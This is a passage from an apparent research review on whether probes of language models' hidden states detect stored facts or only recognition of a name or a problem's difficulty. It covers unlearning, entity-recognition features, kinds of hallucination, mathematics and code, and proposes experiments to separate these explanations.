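The researchers would train the probe on the full model, using questions about real people and about further invented people outside both groups. The probe from Aijaz and colleagues is a suitable starting point, since it worked best at layer 16 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and the signal in their largest model remained after they matched questions by length. After freezing the probe, the researchers would compare its scores on the full and reference models before any unlearning. If questions about the first group get the same scores in both models, and the probe still works on other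 questions in the reference model, it isn't detecting whether those facts are stored. There would then be little point in testing it on the unlearned model.

If the scores do differ, let *F*₁, *U*₁ and *R*₁ be the average scores for the first group in the full, unlearned and reference models, and *F*₂, *U*₂ and *R*₂ those for the second. The share of the expected fall that unlearning achieves is

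[(*F*₁ − *U*₁) − (*F*₂ − *U*₂)] / [(*F*₁ − *R*₁) − (*F*₂ − *R*₂)].

Suppose the first group's scores are 0.80, 0.50 and 0.30, and the second group's are 0.80, 0.75 and 0.80. The share is then (0.30 − 0.05) / (0.50 − 0) = 0.5, so unlearning has moved the scores halfway to those of a model that never learned the facts. Repeating the calculation for accuracy and for the success of a decoder trained on each model's hidden states would show whether the probe follows the model's answers or the information the model still encodes. The decoder's training and test questions should be about different people, so that it can't learn the tested facts during training.

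The researchers should also train a second probe on the unlearned model, leaving both groups out of its training data so it can't learn traces of the unlearning. If the frozen probe's scores fall for both groups but the new probe still gives high scores to the second, the hidden states have probably shifted and the frozen probe no longer fits them. If only the new probe gives low scores to the first group, the model encodes that these facts are missing, but in a direction the frozen probe doesn't use.

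The experiment should test several unlearning methods, including NPO, which trains only on outputs. A method that makes names look unknown would be a useful comparison. If the frozen probe's scores fell only with that method, but accuracy and the decoder's success fell equally with both, the drop in probe scores would probably be due to the training target rather than the loss of the facts.

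## Knowing the fact or recognising the subject

A signal can be specific to one model without showing that the model knows the fact. Suppose a painter appeared hundreds of times in model A's training data but rarely in model B's. A will recognise the name and usually answer more questions about the painter correctly than B. A self-probe that detects only this recognition could beat an external probe on B's hidden states, even on disputed questions. But it would give a high score to every question about the painter, including those that A can't answer.

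KEEN gives each subject a single score, so it can't identify which facts about a subject the model is missing. Probes that score each question may have the same weakness, and an ordinary AUROC would not reveal it. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly for half of the subjects and 20% for the other half. A score that separates the two groups perfectly, but is the same for every question about a subject, has an AUROC of 0.80. AUROC compares pairs of correctly and incorrectly answered questions. In a test set with 3,000 subjects and equally many questions about each, at most one in 3,000 of these pairs has both questions about the same subject. Ranking all the same-subject pairs perfectly would raise the AUROC by less than 0.0002.

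### Features for known and unknown names

The main evidence that models represent recognition itself comes from Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They asked Gemma 2 2B and 9B to complete statements about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and left out the rest.

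They then took the hidden state *x* at the last token of each name and split it into features with a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Yamashita and colleagues later used for unlearning. It approximates the hidden state as

*x* ≈ Σ *a*ⱼ*d*ⱼ + *b*,

where *d*ⱼ is a fixed direction for feature *j*, *a*ⱼ is how active the feature is, and *b* is a constant vector. For each feature, Ferrando and colleagues subtracted the share of unknown subjects on which it was active from the share of known ones, and did the reverse to find features for unknown subjects. They selected the features whose lowest score across the four categories was highest, which ruled out features that worked only for films or only for players.

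In Gemma 2 2B, the best features appeared around layer 9 of 26. The feature for known subjects was active on "Michael Jordan" and "LeBron James", and the feature for unknown subjects was active on "Michael Joordan" and the non-existent film "20 Angry Men".

To test whether the features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues added a multiple of *d*ⱼ to the hidden state while the chat version of the model processed a question. On 100 questions about unknown subjects, strengthening the "unknown" feature raised the refusal rate to almost 100%. It also made the model refuse to answer a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent facts about a non-existent player. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B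 and Llama 3.1 8B. The added vectors were also large, about twice the length of the hidden state.

The features also affect recall. Some attention heads, the units that make up an attention sublayer, copy a subject's attributes to the end of the prompt. These heads attend more to known names, but strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to those names. Recognition therefore seems to influence whether the model retrieves anything about the subject, before it matters which fact the question asks for.

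These experiments can't show that the features track single facts, because the labels describe whole subjects. A player counts as known even if the model gets only two attributes right and all the others wrong. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for known subjects suppress a default tendency to refuse. If such a feature responds to a familiar name when the model lacks the requested fact, the model may answer anyway and get it wrong. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, an informal follow-up to Ferrando and colleagues' work, reports an example in Arabic where Gemma 2 2B confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, but steering its recognition features still worked.

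Recognition could also account for some of the evidence for privileged knowledge. In the models that Ashuach and colleagues tested, the self-probe's advantage on disputed questions became reliable between a quarter and two fifths of the way through the layers. Layer 9 of 26 falls within that range. The match is only suggestive, because the two measurements come from different tokens and mostly different models, but the depth at which the advantage appears is as consistent with recognising a name as with retrieving a fact.

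### Familiar names with missing facts

In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) measured recognition and accuracy on the same subjects. The study gave four Polish language models the names of 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones, and asked who each was. A linear probe read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, and a judge model graded five sampled answers about each famous athlete.

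| Model size (parameters) | Probe's AUROC, famous or invented | Famous athletes with five correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.991 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 1.000 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 0.990 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 0.997 | 33 of 42 |

The grading in the table allows harmless omissions. Under a stricter standard, the numbers of correctly described athletes were 0, 2, 10 and 19. The smallest model thus distinguished famous names from invented ones almost perfectly but rarely described the famous athletes reliably. The probe separated famous athletes from obscure real ones just as well, so odd-looking invented names don't explain its success.

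Predicting which famous athletes a model would describe correctly was much harder. In the eight comparisons with at least eight correctly described and eight wrongly described athletes, the probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.58 to 0.93, and three were no higher than a probe had reached on shuffled labels. The 0.93 came from the largest model and depends on nine wrongly described athletes. It might also reflect differences in fame among the 42 athletes.

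Current models recognise most public figures but still have gaps. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognised 93% of the people in the sample but gave the right country of residence for only 87% of those it recognised. Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised 99% and gave the right country for 88% of those. Gemini also claimed to know a specific person for about 20% of the invented names.

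*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) suggests why such gaps persist. A famous bridge may appear in thousands of texts, but few of them give the year it opened. The study found that the gap between recognising a name and knowing a date was wider for more prominent subjects. Models answered 37–47% of questions about years wrongly, but fewer than 1% of questions about capitals. A model's familiarity with a famous subject is therefore a poor guide to whether it knows the less often mentioned facts about that subject.

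### Errors that look like recall

A model can also retrieve something real about a subject and still give a wrong answer. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) use Barack Obama as an example in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (cited in some later work as Chi et al.). A model that associates Obama with Chicago may correctly complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago", but then wrongly give Chicago as his birthplace too. They call this wrong answer an associated hallucination. An unassociated hallucination doesn't draw on anything the model has learned about the subject, as when a model guesses "Portland" for the birthplace of an unfamiliar Brenda Johnston.

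Cheang and colleagues told the two kinds of error apart by blocking attention to the subject's name and measuring how much the model's output probabilities changed. They classified an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Of LLaMA-3-8B's 12,293 answers, 3,506 were correct, 1,406 were associated errors and 7,381 were unassociated errors.

When the model answered correctly or made an associated error, it followed much the same steps of recall that Geva and colleagues described. It built a strong representation of the subject and passed much of it to the last token. When it made an unassociated error, less information about the subject reached the last token, so the hidden states there mostly reflected the wording of the prompt and resembled one another. At layer 25, their average cosine similarity was about 0.5, compared with 0.2 for correct answers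 and for associated errors.

Cheang and colleagues then tested how well different signals separated each kind of error from correct answers. They trained a separate probe for each comparison. The table shows the AUROCs.

| Signal | LLaMA-3-8B, associated | LLaMA-3-8B, unassociated | Mistral-7B, associated | Mistral-7B, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
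| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Page views for the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

For LLaMA, page views detected unassociated errors nearly as well as the probes did, so the subject's fame may explain much of the probes' success on these errors. Page views were useless for associated errors, which tend to be about well-known subjects, so fame can't easily explain the 0.69 for the last token. The kind of fact still could, if questions about birthplaces, for instance, produce more associated errors than other questions do.

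Some of these results are unsurprising given how Cheang and colleagues classified errors. They acknowledge that they selected associated errors for their dependence on attention to the subject, but point out that disturbing other hidden states gave the same pattern. However, they didn't apply the same filter to correct answers, some of which may depend very little on the subject. A probe could use this difference to separate correct answers from associated errors, so even 0.69 may overstate how well it detects whether an answer is true.

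An overall score would hide most of this weakness because associated errors make up only 16% of LLaMA's errors. A probe with an AUROC of 0.93 on unassociated errors and 0.5 on associated ones would still have an overall AUROC of 0.86. The weakness would matter more for popular subjects. In the most popular of three groups, associated errors made up 14% of all answers and unassociated errors 34%, so nearly three in ten errors were associated.

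Training the model to refuse gave a similar result. After fine-tuning on unassociated errors, LLaMA refused 82% of new questions that led to such errors, but only 28% of those that led to associated errors and 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly. Its refusals therefore did not distinguish associated errors from correct answers.

### How much the names and nouns predict

Ashuach and colleagues tested how much of a self-probe's performance depends on the names and nouns in a question. They put these words into a sentence of the form "This text discusses A, B, and C", gave the target model that sentence instead of the question, and trained new probes on the resulting hidden states. The labels still recorded whether the model had answered the original question correctly.

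They then calculated how much of the original probe's margin over guessing the new probe recovered:

(AUROC_words − 0.5) / (AUROC_question − 0.5).

The recovered share of the full-question probe's margin over chance was 53.7% for Mintaka, 75.0% for TriviaQA and 73.5% for HotpotQA. If the full-question probe has an AUROC of 0.74, recovering 75% of its margin over 0.5 means an AUROC of 0.68. Ashuach and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from familiarity with the concepts in the question.

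The percentages don't measure recognition of the subject alone, because shortening the questions removes the requested relation from only some of them. "What is the capital of Chad?" keeps "capital" and "Chad", which are enough to reconstruct the question. "Who founded the company?" loses "founded", the verb that specifies the relation. What the new probes fail to recover may not be knowledge of single facts either, because shortening also hides whether a question asks for a yes or no, a number or a comparison. On Mintaka, the form of the question made a large difference to accuracy.

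The control also used only the target model's hidden states and the full test sets. Another model might recognise the same names, so the recovered share could mostly reflect difficulty common to both models. Self-probes' small advantage on disputed questions could come from names, from single facts or from both. Researchers could test this by repeating the control with external probes and scoring only the disputed questions. If the self-probe kept its advantage when given only the subject's name, recognition would be enough to explain it.

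### Two questions about one subject

A more direct test compares two questions about the same subject, only one of which the model can answer. Researchers would train the probe on other subjects, then calculate its AUROC within each test subject and average the results. A probe that detects only whether the model recognises the subject would score 0.5 on average.

The probe has to use a token that comes after the requested relation. In "Barack Obama studied in the city of" and "Barack Obama was born in the city of", the hidden state at "Obama" is identical, because later words can't affect earlier tokens in these models. The test should also include late layers. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) found that, at the last token, information about the relation begins to influence the output in the middle layers, but information about the specific answer does so only in late layers. However, information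 may be present before it affects the output.

Questions about the same subject can still differ in difficulty. A probe could succeed by scoring questions about capitals higher than questions about years. Researchers can remove this effect by pairing each of two subjects with each of two relations, as in this example.

| | Birthplace | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Painter A | Model knows | Model doesn't know |
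| Painter B | Model doesn't know | Model knows |

Let *s* be the linear probe's score before the squeezing function σ. The relevant quantity is

*s*(A, birthplace) + *s*(B, teacher) − *s*(A, teacher) − *s*(B, birthplace).

If each score is the sum of one number for the painter and one for the relation, these numbers cancel and the result is zero. A consistently positive result would mean the probe responds to particular combinations of subject and relation.

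However, some combinations are famous in their own right. Many people who know little else about Napoleon's life know that he died on Saint Helena. An external probe could detect that fame, so the self-probe would also have to outperform external probes in the same comparison. Alternatively, researchers could look for pairs of facts about the same subject where two models each know a different one. For example, one model might know painter A's birthplace but not the painter's teacher, while the other knows only the teacher. Each model's self-probe should then give the higher score to the fact its own model knows.

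Teaching the model the facts would give researchers the most control. They could teach it only two of the four facts about each of Dang and colleagues' invented people, chosen at random, and mention every name equally often. Taught and untaught facts would then have the same name familiarity and question difficulty, on average. A probe trained beforehand on questions about real people should give higher scores to questions about the taught facts if it detects stored facts.

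No published study appears to have run the same-subject test. The data from Tamoyan and colleagues are close to what the test requires, because about half of their subjects have both known and forgotten facts. But their AUROC pools all subjects, so it doesn't show how well the probe ranks facts about a single subject. Regrouping the scores by subject, with graded answers as labels, would be a simple first version of the test.

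Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature that responds to the question as a whole. They looked at the last token before the answer in the chat version of Gemma 2B, left out questions the model refused, and searched for features whose activation differed between right and wrong answers. The best feature separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732. On ordinary text, it was active in passages about missing information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. This feature could in principle distinguish two facts about one film, but the test pooled different films, songs and cities, so recognition of the subject may account for much of its success.

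A same-subject test should also report associated errors separately. If a model retrieves "Chicago" for both questions about Obama, a probe that detects successful retrieval may give both a high score. The same probe could still pass the test on questions for which the model retrieves nothing relevant. Pooling the two kinds of error could make it look like a probe that only recognises names.

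## Why factual recall and mathematics give different results

On trivia questions that models answer differently, self-probes had a small but fairly consistent advantage. Ashuach and colleagues ran the same swap of hidden states on mathematics and found no such advantage. They used 10,000 competition problems from MATH and about 1,000 school-level word problems from GSM1K. The models could write up to 2,048 tokens of working for each problem, but only 32 for a trivia answer. The table shows the premium gaps, averaged over layers.

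| Target model | MATH, all | MATH, disputed | GSM1K, all | GSM1K, disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.006 | −0.010 | −0.025 | −0.035 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.005 | −0.011 | −0.014 | +0.012 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.000 | −0.004 | −0.011 | −0.060 |

On disputed MATH problems, the gap stayed close to zero at every depth, whereas on trivia it grew towards later layers. On disputed GSM1K problems, the gap was negative in most layers. Small neural networks gave similar results. Their only significant advantage was 0.005, for Qwen2.5 on the full MATH set.

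The GSM1K results are weak evidence because each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 problems. An AUROC computed on so few problems has a standard error of at least 0.04 to 0.05, which is larger than any of the layer-averaged gaps on trivia. The test could easily miss an advantage of that size, and the negative gaps could be due to chance. When Ashuach and colleagues added the larger Qwen3-32B as a source, the gaps on GSM1K problems where the models disagreed fell to between −0.09 and −0.17, while the gaps on trivia barely changed. The larger model may represent the difficulty of word problems better. But when it disagreed with a smaller model, probably only the larger one had solved the problem in most cases, which leaves few successes for a probe to rank.

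MATH has 2,519 to 2,967 disputed problems per pair, so its results deserve more weight, but they don't rule out a weak private signal. The published figures imply that on disputed MATH problems, both the self-probe and the best external probe had an AUROC of about 0.66 for Gemma, 0.55 for Qwen2.5 and 0.4 for Llama. Public features therefore predicted quite well when Gemma would be the one to succeed, but did worse than chance for Llama, which can happen when a feature helps the other model more. Where public features already predict well, a private signal adds little. By the formula for combining independent signals, a private signal with an AUROC of 0.55 would raise the AUROC of a probe that is otherwise guessing from 0.50 to 0.55, but Gemma's only from 0.66 to 0.667.

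### Problem structure or unfinished reasoning

Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success in mathematics depends on a problem's structure, which any model can represent, rather than on what a particular model has stored. When they gave models only the names and nouns from each problem, probes recovered 75.6% of the margin over guessing on MATH, probably because words like "eigenvalue" reveal the topic and level. On GSM1K the AUROC fell to about 0.49, since words like "savings account" reveal little about the calculation. These results fit the explanation but don't establish it, because the recovered share was almost the same for TriviaQA (75.0%), where self-probes did have an advantage on disputed questions.

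A rival explanation is that a long calculation, unlike recalling a birthplace, mostly happens as the model writes, so the hidden state at the end of the question may not yet contain anything specific about whether the calculation will succeed. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024) supports this for multi-step arithmetic. It used linear probes at different tokens and layers to find where each variable's value first became readable, and concluded that models work out the answers during their written reasoning. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that their trivia probes did much worse on mathematics than on other factual questions. This is expected if the probes detect successful retrieval, but it doesn't show which explanation of the missing gap is right.

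Some disputes may also be due to chance. Two models that each had an 83% chance of solving every problem would disagree on 28% of them, the average rate on MATH, even though neither was better than the other at any problem. No probe could predict those disputes. Chance can't explain all the disagreement on MATH, because Gemma's probes would not have reached 0.66 if it did.

Repeated attempts show roughly how much luck matters. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, analysed 256 attempts by a small reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, at each of 128 MATH problems. The success rate of the other 255 attempts at a problem predicted an attempt's outcome with an AUROC of 0.981, so luck rarely decided the result. But 94% of the failures came from 22 problems, and on those the model succeeded 61% of the time. Most disputed problems are probably of this kind, where another attempt would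 often have given a different result. Ashuach and colleagues always chose the most likely next token, so their models' answers would not vary between attempts, but a small change in wording might have had a similar effect.

Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by having models answer simple mathematics problems without written working, which would force them to do the calculation before producing the first token of the answer. Self-probes should then gain an advantage if timing explains why they have none in mathematics, but not if the problem's structure makes success equally predictable from any model. Ashuach and colleagues tested mathematics only with written working.

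### Difficulty for people, for models and for one model

Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that models encode their own notion of difficulty in mathematics, which seems to contradict these results. But their probes predicted difficulty for students better than they predicted the model's own success rate. For GPT-OSS-20B, the rank correlation between the probe's predictions and the model's success rate fell as the model reasoned for longer, while the correlation with human difficulty hardly changed.

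| Reasoning effort | Share of problems solved | Probe, human difficulty | Probe, own success rate | Word frequencies, own success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.603 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Medium | 0.778 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| High | 0.837 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The timing explanation predicts this fall, since more of the computation happens after the probe reads the hidden states. But some of the fall may come from the labels, because Lugoloobi and colleagues estimated GPT-OSS-20B's success rate on each problem from only five attempts. A problem that the model solves 80% of the time will give five successes out of five about a third of the time, so the estimates can't rank problems well when most success rates are high. In the last column, a classifier that used only word frequencies, and not the model's hidden states, lost almost as much as the probe did, which also suggests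 that the labels contributed.

The model's average AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64, but about four fifths of that fall comes from AIME, a competition with only 30 test problems, nearly all of which the model solved at high effort. On MATH, the AUROC did not fall (0.848 at low effort and 0.855 at high). The fall from 0.793 to 0.691 on the problems with human ratings is better evidence, because that test set has 2,975 problems.

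The conclusions of the two studies are compatible because they compare the model with different groups. We can write the difficulty of question *j* for model *i* as

*d*ᵢⱼ = *h*ⱼ + *m*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ,

where *h* is the difficulty that people and models share, *m* is what makes a question harder or easier for language models in general than for people, and *e* is specific to one model. Comparing a model with students, as Lugoloobi and colleagues did, accounts only for *h*. Comparing it with other models accounts for both *h* and *m*. A probe could therefore predict a model's failures better than human ratings do by detecting *m*, and still have no advantage over a probe on another model's hidden states.

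There is good evidence that *m* matters. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) estimated the difficulty of questions from the results of many models. The estimates also held for models outside that group, but correlated only weakly with most human measures of difficulty. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) found a closer but still imperfect relation between models' error rates and human difficulty labels. Models also judge difficulty similarly. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), models' estimates of how hard exam questions were for students agreed more with one another than with the students' results, including on SAT mathematics.

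Lugoloobi and colleagues' data would allow a test that swaps hidden states between models, though they did not run one. Several of their models attempted the same problems, so one could train a probe on Qwen2.5-Math-7B's hidden states to predict GPT-OSS-20B's success rate. If this probe predicted as well as GPT-OSS-20B's own probe, there would be no need to assume that the latter detects *e*.

### Two attempts at the same question

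Comparing a model's right and wrong attempts at the same question removes the influence of difficulty completely. Bulut splits the AUROC into two parts:

AUROC = *λ* · AUROC_within + (1 − *λ*) · AUROC_between.

Here *λ* is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both attempts answer the same question. A pre-generation probe gives each question a single score, so every such pair is a tie and AUROC_within is exactly 0.5, even if the probe detects privileged knowledge perfectly. The within-question comparison therefore needs a reading taken after generation has begun, and it can only show how early in the response signs of success or failure appear.

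Early in long mathematical reasoning, probes find little sign of whether a particular attempt will succeed. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reported that a probe could predict success with an AUROC of 0.84 after four tokens of reasoning. Bulut closely reproduced this with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, getting 0.849. But when Bulut used the same probe to compare attempts at the same problem, on the 22 problems with mixed results, the AUROC was 0.496, and it stayed close to 0.5 up to 512 tokens. This suggests the original probe had mostly detected which problems were hard. Subtracting each problem's average hidden state before training helped only a little, giving 0.556 at 32 tokens.

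*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, first posted in July 2026, did find an early signal. Looped models run the same layers several times for each token. The study tested one with 2.6 billion parameters on artificial logic questions, which give some facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. A probe read the hidden states over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and the test covered only attempts in which the model had not yet stated an answer. The probe ranked right attempts above wrong ones at the same question with an AUROC of 0.740 (95% interval 0.636 to 0.831), based on 73 pairs of attempts at 43 questions. Token probabilities and features of the question reached only 0.52.

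Much of this signal seems to come from wrong attempts reaching their answers sooner. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe ranked 76% correctly when the wrong attempt reached its answer first, but only 52% when it did not. A simple classifier that used the words and letter sequences in the prompt and the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe, so the information was also available in the text and the result is not evidence of privileged knowledge. The result also did not clearly extend to mathematics. On the school-level problems of GSM8K, the AUROC was 0.53, with an interval that included 0.5. On the logic questions, a second version of the model gave an AUROC of 0.57, which was also inconclusive.

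These findings make the timing explanation more plausible. If hidden states predict little about an attempt's outcome even after the model has started writing, they probably predict little beforehand. The findings don't rule out the structural explanation, because a model's average success rate on a problem could still depend on features that every model represents.

### Code and common sense

Ashuach and colleagues left programming and common-sense reasoning for later work, and no published study appears to have compared self-probes with external probes on disputed questions in either domain. Varshney and colleagues included programming tasks in their swap but pooled them with other benchmarks and did not examine disputed questions separately. Xiao and colleagues compared models on MMLU, which mixes recall with reasoning.

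Probes can predict success at programming, but existing studies don't show whether the signal is private to the model. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* tests a single model, without using another model's hidden states for comparison. On the same benchmark, Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes reached AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.91 for three small models, but word frequencies alone gave 0.83 to 0.86. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) distinguished working from faulty programs for the same task with AUROCs of 0.842 for one model and 0.677 for another. However, their probes had access to the generated code, and the models' token probabilities did about as well.

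Programming would be a useful test because it combines recall, such as how a library function works, with reasoning about an algorithm. If self-probes had an advantage only on tasks that depend on obscure libraries, the likely source would be stored knowledge. Luck may also matter less than on mixed mathematics problems. In the single-model study, the model failed 266 of the 444 tasks at first and solved only 20 of these in up to four more attempts, even though it could see the error messages.

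Common-sense questions could also help separate the two explanations. Like trivia questions, they usually have short answers that need no written working, but they rarely depend on obscure facts. If self-probes do badly in mathematics only because the reasoning comes later, they should have an advantage on common-sense questions. If their advantage depends on facts that some models have learned and others haven't, it should be small or absent.
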